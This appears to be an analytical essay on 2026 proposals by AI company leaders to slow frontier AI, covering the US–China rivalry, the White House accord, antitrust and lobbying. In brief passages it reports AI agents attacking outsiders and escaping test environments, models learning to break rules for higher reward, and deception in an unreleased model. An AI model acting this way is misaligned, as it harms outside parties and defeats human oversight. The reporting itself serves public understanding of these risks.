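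The leader gains the same total extra time however much it slows down. If it has a lead of L months and slows to a fraction s of its old speed while its rival continues at that old speed, the rival catches up after L/(1 − s) months. In that time the leader makes progress that would have taken sL/(1 − s) months at the old speed, so the slowdown always adds L months. A gentler slowdown spreads those months over a longer period.

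Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two. In January 2025 he had estimated that DeepSeek was seven to ten months behind, and Anthropic's 2028 paper described a lead of 12 to 24 months only in a scenario where Washington tightens chip controls. These figures imply that democracies could not yet gain that much time by acting alone. They would need a longer lead or an agreement with China. Chip controls, which Amodei had also supported in earlier essays, belong in a plan for slowing down because they could lengthen the lead.

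The arithmetic leaves out the possibility that Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did. Anthropic itself says that Chinese companies stay close partly through distillation, so they would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. In *America First*, mtslive similarly asks whether the United States could pace AI without any agreement, since it is the only country that can produce a frontier model. If Chinese developers depend on American ones that much, democracies could slow down for longer than Amodei allowed, and the case for hurrying to stay ahead of China would be weaker.

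Bauschard objects to Amodei's description of the danger from China. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that "US companies are carefully preventing". A few pages earlier, he had described an American company's agents attacking outsiders and admitted that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Those incidents make it hard to defend his contrast between careful American developers and careless Chinese ones. His other argument, that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies, does not depend on that contrast.

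### November and December: speed limits and how to measure them

In Part 2, Amodei moved from a plan for companies to an outline for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The law would require every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, instead of leaving this as a voluntary step by Anthropic. A White House accord had by then also encouraged the idea. A speed limit would go further than anything Anthropic had previously asked a legislature for, because it would restrain a company even if its models passed their tests.

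Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that a company that complied should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). OpenAI and Google had taken roughly the opposite position in March 2025, when they asked for relief from state laws and some protection from liability.

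Amodei also answered the argument that safety rules would hand China the lead. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, he said that the United States had other ways to hold China back, that it had to weigh the worry about China against the need for safety, and that its advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He then asked Congress to pass three of the chip bills it was considering, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei thus used the rivalry with China to help clear the way for rules on Anthropic, but the cost of the chip bills would still fall on Nvidia and the makers of chipmaking machines.

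Mowshowitz supports the bills and most of the outline but doubts the theory behind the outline. Amodei says Anthropic can best move competitors toward safer practices when it leads the industry, but concedes that its lead also speeds the industry up. Mowshowitz believes even the safest company's practices are inadequate, in which case spreading them doesn't justify the extra speed.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal, which The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes as an agreement among AI companies on a series of limits that would change over time. A company could take its models past each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A year and a half earlier, Altman had told the Senate that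 requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A perplexity of ten means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next word is equal to that of an even choice among ten candidates, so better models have lower scores. Perplexity is attractive as a yardstick because evaluators can calculate it for any model on the same passages of text, and because it has historically fallen as models have become more capable.

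Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

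The most serious objection is that a company that had reached the perplexity limit would put its effort into reinforcement learning. Developers use reinforcement learning after training a model to predict text, to make it better at tasks such as programming. This second stage can add a great deal of ability without improving the model's predictions. It also rewards the model for results, so the model may learn to break rules for a better score.

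Kaplan's answer was mostly about engineering. The two companies had taken opposite sides on SB 1047 two years earlier, and they were now arguing about how to measure a limit they both wanted.

### What changed after January, and what did not

| | **Amodei in January 2026** | **Amodei in September and November 2026** |
|---|---|---|
| **Slowing down** | A substantial slowdown is "fundamentally untenable" | Companies must slow down, and a law should set speed limits |
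| **Evidence of danger** | Too weak for drastic action | Strong enough, after the acceleration and the Hugging Face incident |
| **Rules for developers** | Disclosure first, more if the evidence grows | Tests, audits and embedded evaluators |
| **Talks with China** | Perhaps on biological weapons | On AI safety more broadly |
| **Stopping or pausing AI** | Not feasible | "Infeasible and undesirable" |
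| **Chips for China** | None | None |
| **Room to slow down** | As much as the democratic lead allows | As much as the democratic lead allows |

Amodei's position changed between January and September, but less than the titles of his essays suggest. In January he already wanted democracies to build a lead and use some of it to proceed more carefully. By September he had decided it was time to do so. He had said in January that stronger evidence might change his view within the year, and the events of the summer provided some. His view of China hardly changed. The week he published the September essay, he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", according to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

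Amodei changed his view of what the rivalry with China implies for American safety rules. In February 2025 he thought the people who warned that China would jump ahead if America slowed down were "absolutely correct". In November 2026 he thought America could tolerate the delay.

His statement that a pause is infeasible and undesirable can be reconciled with Anthropic's position in June, when the company expected to join a pause that other developers verifiably observed. Amodei gave three reasons for his view in Part 2: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. A verifiable pause that included China would remove the first reason and most of what makes a pause infeasible. The promised benefits are a strong argument against stopping for good but a much weaker one against stopping for a year. So Amodei could support a temporary,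 verifiable pause that included China without taking back what he wrote in November.

The third reason could change the most. If Anthropic concluded that AI could not be built safely, he wrote, "we would stop". He did not make this depend on what China or anyone else did, though Anthropic had argued in June that one company stopping alone would accomplish little.

### Can a government bargain with a country it is holding back?

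Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes from the Global Times, called the September proposal hostile. Xiang said Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, but asks for restrictions on chips, computing power and models to slow China down and openly tries to widen the American lead.

Amodei answers in part that the two policies cover different things. Washington and Beijing can warn each other about accidents without either side falling behind, and he noted with approval that they had begun to do so. They might also work together to keep biological weapons away from terrorists. The United States and the Soviet Union made agreements of this sort while the West restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc.

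That works for agreements that don't change the balance of power, but an agreement on pace would change it. In June, Anthropic's own example of successful verification was the treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Both sides had missiles to destroy, whereas China would be promising to stay behind. Amodei's plan also rules out giving China chips in return, though they are the most obvious thing Washington has to offer.

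Amodei has long argued that the United States will get a better agreement from a position of strength. One version of this argument should appeal to Beijing. If AI is speeding up AI research, the leader's advantage may grow every month, and a limit on frontier AI would mainly restrain the leader. A Chinese government that expected to fall further behind might prefer a limit to an open race. It would have much less reason to accept one if it expected to catch up, so the chip controls could make an agreement more likely by making catching up look unrealistic.

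They could also do the reverse. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. Beijing would also have to decide whether Washington would use its lead for safety, and Amodei has said he also wants the lead to prevent Chinese domination.

The export controls would also make verification harder. Inspectors who counted chips in Chinese data centers to check on a slowdown would also find any smuggled ones, which would give Washington evidence for further enforcement. The United States could promise to overlook those chips, but that would weaken the controls Amodei wants to strengthen.

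In his interview with Leicht, Singer expects China's refusal to soften as its own companies see dangerous behavior in their models. Fear of a shared danger could then persuade Beijing in place of an offer of chips. But unless that fear were strong enough for Beijing to accept permanent second place, Washington would have to offer something other than chips.

Amodei would let democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, so they could not slow down if a Chinese company caught up. OpenAI's proposal, from Altman and Brockman, would instead base limits on what a model can do and whether its developer has adequate safeguards. Read strictly, that rule would hold an American company to the limit even if a Chinese competitor exceeded it. It also doesn't require anyone to keep China behind, which makes it an easier basis for talks with Beijing.

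But an agreement among companies would restrain a Chinese developer only if that developer signed it or its government imposed the same limits. The companies could also agree to raise the limits at any time, and a Chinese model just above the current limit would strongly tempt them to do so. In its statement on the July petition, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI said the world needs to pace AI and referred to work led by the US government, but did not mention China. Altman has therefore avoided the contradiction in Amodei's plan mostly by leaving open how to deal with China.

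## How Washington and Beijing answered the slowdown proposals

Amodei's September plan required unwelcome steps from both governments. Washington would have to help American companies slow down, and Beijing would have to cooperate on safety with a country that was withholding chips from it. Chinese officials and newspapers responded mostly to the plan's call to hold China back, and President Trump mostly to its call for a slowdown.

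### Beijing's answer

China's foreign ministry replied on 14 September, two days after the essay came out. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In his quoted remarks, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a limit on the pace of AI.

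The commerce ministry had been harsher on 9 September, before Amodei published his essay. It accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua in the state magazine Beijing Review. The ministry was responding to the American security agencies that had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. A spokesperson called distillation a normal technique that American companies also use, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

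So the ministry was not replying to the slowdown proposal, but it had in effect already rejected one of Amodei's requests, a crackdown on distillation. The same spokesperson said China was willing to hold constructive talks on AI with the United States on equal terms.

Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI in an editorial on 13 September. Its news article the next day, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), reported that the essay mentions China 12 times and quoted Amodei's prediction that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The prediction is more damaging than the count because a reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude from it that the lead is the real goal. In Amodei's plan, a wider lead gives democracies more room to slow down.

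Amodei had called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", but Global Times reported only that he described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". Omitting "the autocratic country" turned a comparison with other autocracies into praise.

In this article, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wants to cooperate with China and contain it at the same time. The objection also comes from outside Chinese state media. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that Beijing would see an obvious problem. If Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

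Other researchers quoted by Global Times thought Amodei's motives were commercial. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs work on AI for robots at a research institute in Shenzhen and used to work with Amodei, said that an AI company gains political importance and a higher valuation when people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics said in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published on 18 September, that the proposals were meant to "consolidate technological hegemony". The phrase comes from the commerce ministry, but here a researcher, not a ministry, applied it to the slowdown.

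These people may well believe what they said, and some Americans agree with them. But a state newspaper chooses whom to quote, so its articles are good evidence of what the authorities want readers to hear but weak evidence of what Chinese AI researchers think. Some of those researchers signed the extinction statement in 2023.

Chinese leaders did not deny that AI is dangerous either. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Xi Jinping told Trump in Washington on 24 September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Xi's statement treated AI as a shared threat but included no test, limit or inspection, so he could make it without slowing down any Chinese company.

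### Trump's answer and the "gift to China"

On 13 September Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". ABC reported that he said this to reporters in Ireland, but *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) describes it as one of many posts on Truth Social, Trump's social network.

On 26 September, just after Xi's visit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. He compared the fear that AI will kill everyone to climate change and the Russia investigation, both of which he calls hoaxes. He also rejected working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

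Trump and Amodei agree that America is ahead and should stay ahead. Amodei thinks the lead gives democracies time to work on safety, but Trump sees it as a reason not to take that time. Rivalry with China was Trump's main argument against the slowdown, though he didn't necessarily get it from AI companies. His administration had declared a race for global dominance more than a year earlier.

Leavy, writing for the opinion site UnHerd, argues that there are two ways to win the race, reaching superintelligence first or owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan endangers both. Leavy thinks China is already winning on open-weight models. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, and developing countries are quickly adopting Chinese AI.

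He has a point about open-weight models. Amodei wants it to be possible to withdraw a dangerous model, but nobody can withdraw a file that thousands of people have already copied. If only American developers had to meet that condition, Chinese models would become even more dominant among free models. But China took the lead in open-weight models before any slowdown, so speed alone will not win it back. On superintelligence, Amodei had already proposed limiting any slowdown by democracies alone to the size of their lead. This was meant to keep China from passing them, though critics can doubt that anyone can measure the lead that precisely.

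David Sacks, a Trump ally who had advised him on AI, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted him with approval. They agreed that the companies wanted to protect their own position, but Sacks wanted American AI to move faster, while Global Times wanted America to stop holding China back.

### The White House accord

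On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, which he ordered federal agencies that day to adopt. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

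They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal check.** A team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
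3. **An outside check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first commitment covers loss of control, a danger that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had avoided naming in their 2025 submissions on the AI Action Plan. The change probably came because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had since given officials evidence of the danger by disclosing tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

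The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

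None of the four commitments limits the pace of AI or gives China a role. A company could meet all of them and still double the speed of its research, as long as its controls kept working. The outside check is closest to what Amodei had asked for, but a yearly visit from an auditor could satisfy it, and he wanted evaluators to have the same continuing access as employees.

Even this partial match is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence. Illinois had already passed its law on outside audits, so the idea was familiar. Anthropic had also already promised to admit outside evaluators. Musk's company, which scored well below Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, would probably have to change more to comply with the accord, and nobody can penalize it if it doesn't.

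### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement on pace would have gone further than the accord, but it might have broken antitrust law even if the companies made it for safety reasons.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies hold safety talks, and Altman said that safety work need not wait for one (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

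The subscribers will need to show that there was an agreement. Musk's "Dario is right" and Altman's endorsement show that competitors held the same opinion, and American courts usually require more than that. Even so, the suit gives companies a reason to be vague in public about what they would limit and by how much, when the government and outside researchers need those details.

Altman is right about much of the work, since OpenAI can test its models, delay a release or stop a training run without asking a competitor. He slowed some of OpenAI's development that September, writing that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". But the shared limits that he and Brockman proposed in November would be an agreement among competitors about how capable their products may be, and OpenAI would need legal protection for that as much as Anthropic would.

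The administration could not provide full antitrust protection by itself. The Justice Department can promise not to prosecute, but that would not stop customers from suing, so a complete exemption would take an act of Congress. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, published in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their opposition is understandable, since executives who may legally discuss when to release their models could easily move on to discussing prices.

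The accord left the legal question open. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, and Trump's signature gives those meetings political cover but not legal immunity. Agreeing to delay building a model is also much riskier legally than agreeing on how to test it.

### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI before the companies asked for a slowdown. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the decision on 19 May, after Trump's visit to Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Hugging Face attack also came later, so neither it nor the companies' proposals can have caused the decision, though they may have made the talks more urgent.

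The September summit made the talks more concrete. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a channel through which the two governments could contact each other about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, the escape of an American company's agents into Chinese computers would seem to qualify, but a Chinese company's discovery of deception in an unreleased model might not.

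Beijing confirmed the channel and the November dialogue in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American name. Trump said of AI at the summit, "We didn't spend that much time talking about it".

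The companies had opportunities to influence the summit. Altman, Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk attended the state dinner, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council that week. OpenAI also called for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already focused on creating an incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before. The resemblance between OpenAI's request and the result is weak evidence that the company influenced it, because the Cold War hotline was a well-known precedent.

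The channel is also a partial answer to Lee's question about what cooperation could look like. Washington can warn Beijing about a runaway agent without selling it chips or revealing how its best models work. For the same reason, the channel does not slow AI development in either country. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

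Trump continued to reject a larger role for China. Days after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported both his refusal and the accord.

The two presidents met again in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on its security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump nevertheless said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. He gave no details. His two positions are compatible if he meant arrangements between the two governments rather than global rules.

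Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Such a rule could prevent a dangerous mistake in a war, but it would not affect how quickly OpenAI or Alibaba trains its next model.

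### What each message had produced by early December

The table compares Amodei's main requests with what the American government had done. The chip and distillation measures had other supporters, and some of these measures predated his essay, so a match does not mean that his requests led to them.

| Request | Main reason for it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluators with continuing access** | Shared threat | A voluntary commitment to outside checks, but no federal requirement |
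| **Limits on the pace of AI** | Shared threat | None; Trump refused to put on "brakes" |
| **Coordination with China on safety** | Shared threat | An agreed dialogue, an incident channel and a statement that guardrails are needed |
| **No advanced chips for China** | Rivalry, and a lead to spend on safety | The best chips still restricted, H200 sales allowed, new bills not yet law |
| **Action against distillation** | Rivalry | Official accusations, a White House memo and a bill approved in committee |

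The requests based on rivalry had more legal backing, because the chip controls had been in force since 2022 and Congress was close to strengthening them. Those based on the shared threat had produced promises and a way to communicate. Trump agreed with Amodei that America must stay ahead of China, but then allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200. He also cited the American lead as a reason to refuse a slowdown, whereas Amodei wanted to use that lead to slow down.

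## Belief, audience or commercial interest: explanations for the double message

Trump used America's lead over China as a reason to refuse the slowdown that Amodei wanted. Anthropic has kept making that argument, which one would not expect from a company that mainly wanted a slowdown. Companies may voice both messages for at least four reasons, and more than one can apply to the same company.

### Four explanations

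Executives may believe both warnings. Amodei makes the best case for this explanation, having argued at length that the dangers are connected. Amadori and colleagues distinguish people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world from people who expect superintelligence to escape control. The two groups largely agree on how fast AI will advance but disagree about whether anyone can control it. Someone unsure about control can reasonably fear both outcomes.

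Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's version, because Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but assumes, in discussing China, that it will obey the state that built it. Amodei partly avoids this contradiction in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he writes that Chinese projects will run alignment risks and that "even if they avoid those risks", they could dominate democracies. If executives are sincere, we would expect them to have given similar warnings before they had anything to sell, to repeat them in private, and sometimes to ask for things that hurt their companies.

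Another explanation is that companies choose the argument their audience will act on. Platformer compared this to hiding a pill in peanut butter. Companies would do it because, as Samm Sacks of New America said, attaching the word China gets things done in Washington. If this explanation is right, a company's arguments should change with the listener while its requests stay much the same, and it should talk less about China once officials are afraid of AI itself.

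Commercial interest could explain the double message. In *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, Earle (2026) quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." The article also reports lawmakers' complaints that Anthropic is using safety to shut out rivals. Calls to beat China can also protect a company by giving lawmakers a reason to leave it alone or to restrict its foreign competitors. If this explanation is right, we would expect companies to ask for rules that mostly burden others, and each company's view of China to suit its business.

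The last explanation is that nobody planned the double message. Founders may worry about extinction, while their policy staff worry about the next meeting with a senator and their investors worry about returns. Employees who publicly contradict their employers make the best case for this explanation. If it is right, a company's documents should be inconsistent with each other, and the bluntest warnings should come from people who neither sell nor lobby.

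### Early statements, private statements and costs

The line about superhuman machine intelligence that Senator Blumenthal read to Altman in 2023 came from a February 2015 blog post, written nearly a year before OpenAI's founding. That June, Altman said AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was already helping to set up OpenAI, so the June remark was not entirely disinterested, but he had no product to advertise and no regulator to fend off. His argument about China is more clearly tied to self-interest, since its first known appearance is in the 2017 funding pitch to intelligence officials.

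Some people who feared a catastrophe also wanted chip controls before Anthropic sold anything, though most of them worked outside the companies. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the controls of October 2022 to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic. The think tanks CSET and RAND, which helped shape Biden's policy, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risk. These supporters were not entirely separate from the companies, since Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

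The public learns what executives say in private only through reporters and leaks. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz writes that Mark Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 and tried to get him to tone down his warnings about AI, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. This suggests that at least one executive thought talk of extinction would bring regulation and hurt his business. An employee of a leading AI company later told a journalist that they had privately discussed the subject with nearly everyone relevant, and that the concern was usually genuine. This is weak evidence, because the employee was anonymous and had an obvious reason to defend colleagues.

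Warnings that staff give under their own names are more persuasive evidence of belief. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned in September 2026 and accused the frontier companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X, and Evan Hubinger publicly backed it while still leading alignment science at the company. Axios also reports that the AI companies were in "full panic" because the public disliked AI. A public warning that AI might kill people was therefore unlikely to be a marketing tactic.

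But Coxon and Hubinger can be sincere even if their chief executive is not. Their statements fit the organizational explanation at least as well, as does the July petition, which a much larger share of staff signed at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The clearest internal split is at OpenAI, which praised New York's RAISE Act while its president was helping to fund a campaign against the law's sponsor.

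The two companies also differ in how they use the China argument. In 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane used China to argue against state laws, and in 2026 he praised such laws without mentioning China. OpenAI's argument changed when its request changed, as one would expect if the company chose the argument to serve the request. Anthropic's use of China is harder to explain as a way to get a hearing for safety. Its Action Plan submission did leave out loss of control, which fits that explanation, but Amodei still asked for chip controls in September 2026, when members of Congress were already alarmed about AI itself. If he had used China only to get a hearing for safety, he could have dropped the argument then.

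Anthropic gave up revenue from Chinese-owned customers and agreed to admit outside evaluators, and Amodei now wants legal limits on how fast his company can advance. These concessions are easier to explain by belief than by commercial interest, although a company near the front may also benefit if everyone slows down.

### What the lobbying filings show

Federal law requires companies that lobby to report each quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised. Executives write essays partly for the public, but few people read these reports, so the reports are useful for checking which issues a company raises with officials.

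The table's figures are for the second quarter of 2026 and come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The issues listed for Google and Microsoft are from the previous quarter and come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

| Company | Spending, April to June 2026 | Issues include |
|---|---|---|
| **Meta** | $5.99 million | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
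| **Google** | $3.57 million | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, workforce training |
| **Microsoft** | $2.69 million | Education, tax, digital trade, patents, cloud computing, copyright |
| **Anthropic** | Nearly $2 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards |
| **OpenAI** | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy |

Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026.

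*Lobbying Report* (2026), Anthropic's own form for the second quarter, lists 25 items under the heading for the computer industry. Seven concern export controls, chips or distillation, including the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Others cover energy, health care, jobs, military purchasing and children's safety. None mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control, although in June, the last month of the quarter, Amodei asked for a law to block dangerous models. The form allows such entries, since another registrant listed "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" next to several chip bills.

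Anthropic's lobbyists may have raised tests for loss of control, since they reported lobbying on AI "oversight" and on "legislation, regulations and standards", either of which could include them. The form also doesn't show how much a company spent on each issue or which side it took. Nvidia and AMD lobbied on export controls too, and Nvidia wanted looser ones.

Even "export controls" is ambiguous in Anthropic's case. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, and its models went offline while the company rushed to negotiate. Some of its lobbying that quarter was presumably meant to get its own products back on the market. But Anthropic was already lobbying on chips before then. Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter and listed export controls, distillation and the Overwatch Act.

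The issues OpenAI lobbied on are easier to interpret. Copyright and infrastructure affect the cost of training and running models, and OpenAI had also invoked China on both in 2025. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the two companies had different goals, because each was trying to reduce the risks to its own business. That fits the commercial explanation, but a sincere company's lobbyists would also spend much of their time on issues that affect its costs.

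Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. It quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He exaggerates, since Anthropic has spent heavily in favor of some rules, and POGO notes that the companies differ. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that the AI companies also raised antitrust that quarter. They would need to raise it if they wanted to agree on a slowdown or if they wanted legal cover for cooperating on something else.

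### The charge of regulatory capture

Trump's ally David Sacks, critics on the left and Chinese commentators all say that AI companies use fear to get the rules they want, but disagree about which rules those are. Sacks thinks the companies want safety rules that hold back competitors. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks Amodei wants protection from Chinese open-source models.

Many critics on the left think the companies want to avoid rules altogether. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by asking for more research into harms that were already well documented. He thinks AI companies achieve the same result by talking about enormous future harms. He points out that in spring 2023 European politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted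 information. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the language of the extinction statement and praising voluntary rules in America. She later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

Kayser-Bril has a point about attention, because a politician who has one hour for AI can't spend it on both extinction and biased hiring software. But the order of events doesn't show that the first caused the last, and lobbying over costs and competition could also have weakened the Act. He thinks executives more likely noticed that the story worked than agreed on the strategy in secret. Altman's 2015 post is evidence against the claim that companies invented the danger to escape the rules of 2023, though they could still have exploited a fear they already had.

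David Sacks and Kayser-Bril also make nearly opposite predictions. If Sacks is right, warnings of catastrophe should lead to burdensome laws that small companies can't afford to comply with, whereas Kayser-Bril's explanation implies that they should lead to voluntary promises and weak laws. The American record through 2026 looks more like Kayser-Bril's prediction, with three disclosure laws and an accord that nobody can enforce. However, the companies' opposition to SB 1047 explains that outcome at least as well as their warnings do.

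Most of the largest technology companies have not used the supposed strategy of controlling regulators through fear of extinction. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven when a New Yorker writer asked him about human obsolescence. There were exceptions, such as Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the extinction statement. But if the strategy were a good one, the companies with the most lobbyists would presumably have tried it. Zuckerberg has preferred to emphasize rivalry, stressing "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" in an August 2026 essay that Rendall and colleagues cite.

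This rules out a single industry strategy, but Anthropic or OpenAI could still have its own. A young company that can't outspend Meta might well try to become the one that governments trust.

The companies' replies to the charge of regulatory capture have been uneven. Altman tried to answer it in advance in 2023 by asking that the licensing requirement cover only OpenAI, Google and a few other leaders. The Washington Examiner reports that Amodei, after a public quarrel with David Sacks, published a post about how closely Anthropic had worked with the Trump administration. Anthropic had, for example, signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. This answers the suspicion that Anthropic is hostile to Trump but not the charge of capture, because a company can cooperate with a government and still try to capture it.

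Anthropic can better answer the charge of commercial self-interest by pointing to the state laws it supported, which exempt almost every startup and burden Anthropic as well as its large competitors. The charge is harder to answer over SB 1047, where Anthropic asked for changes that gave companies more control over their own safety plans, and over distillation, where the restrictions would fall entirely on others.

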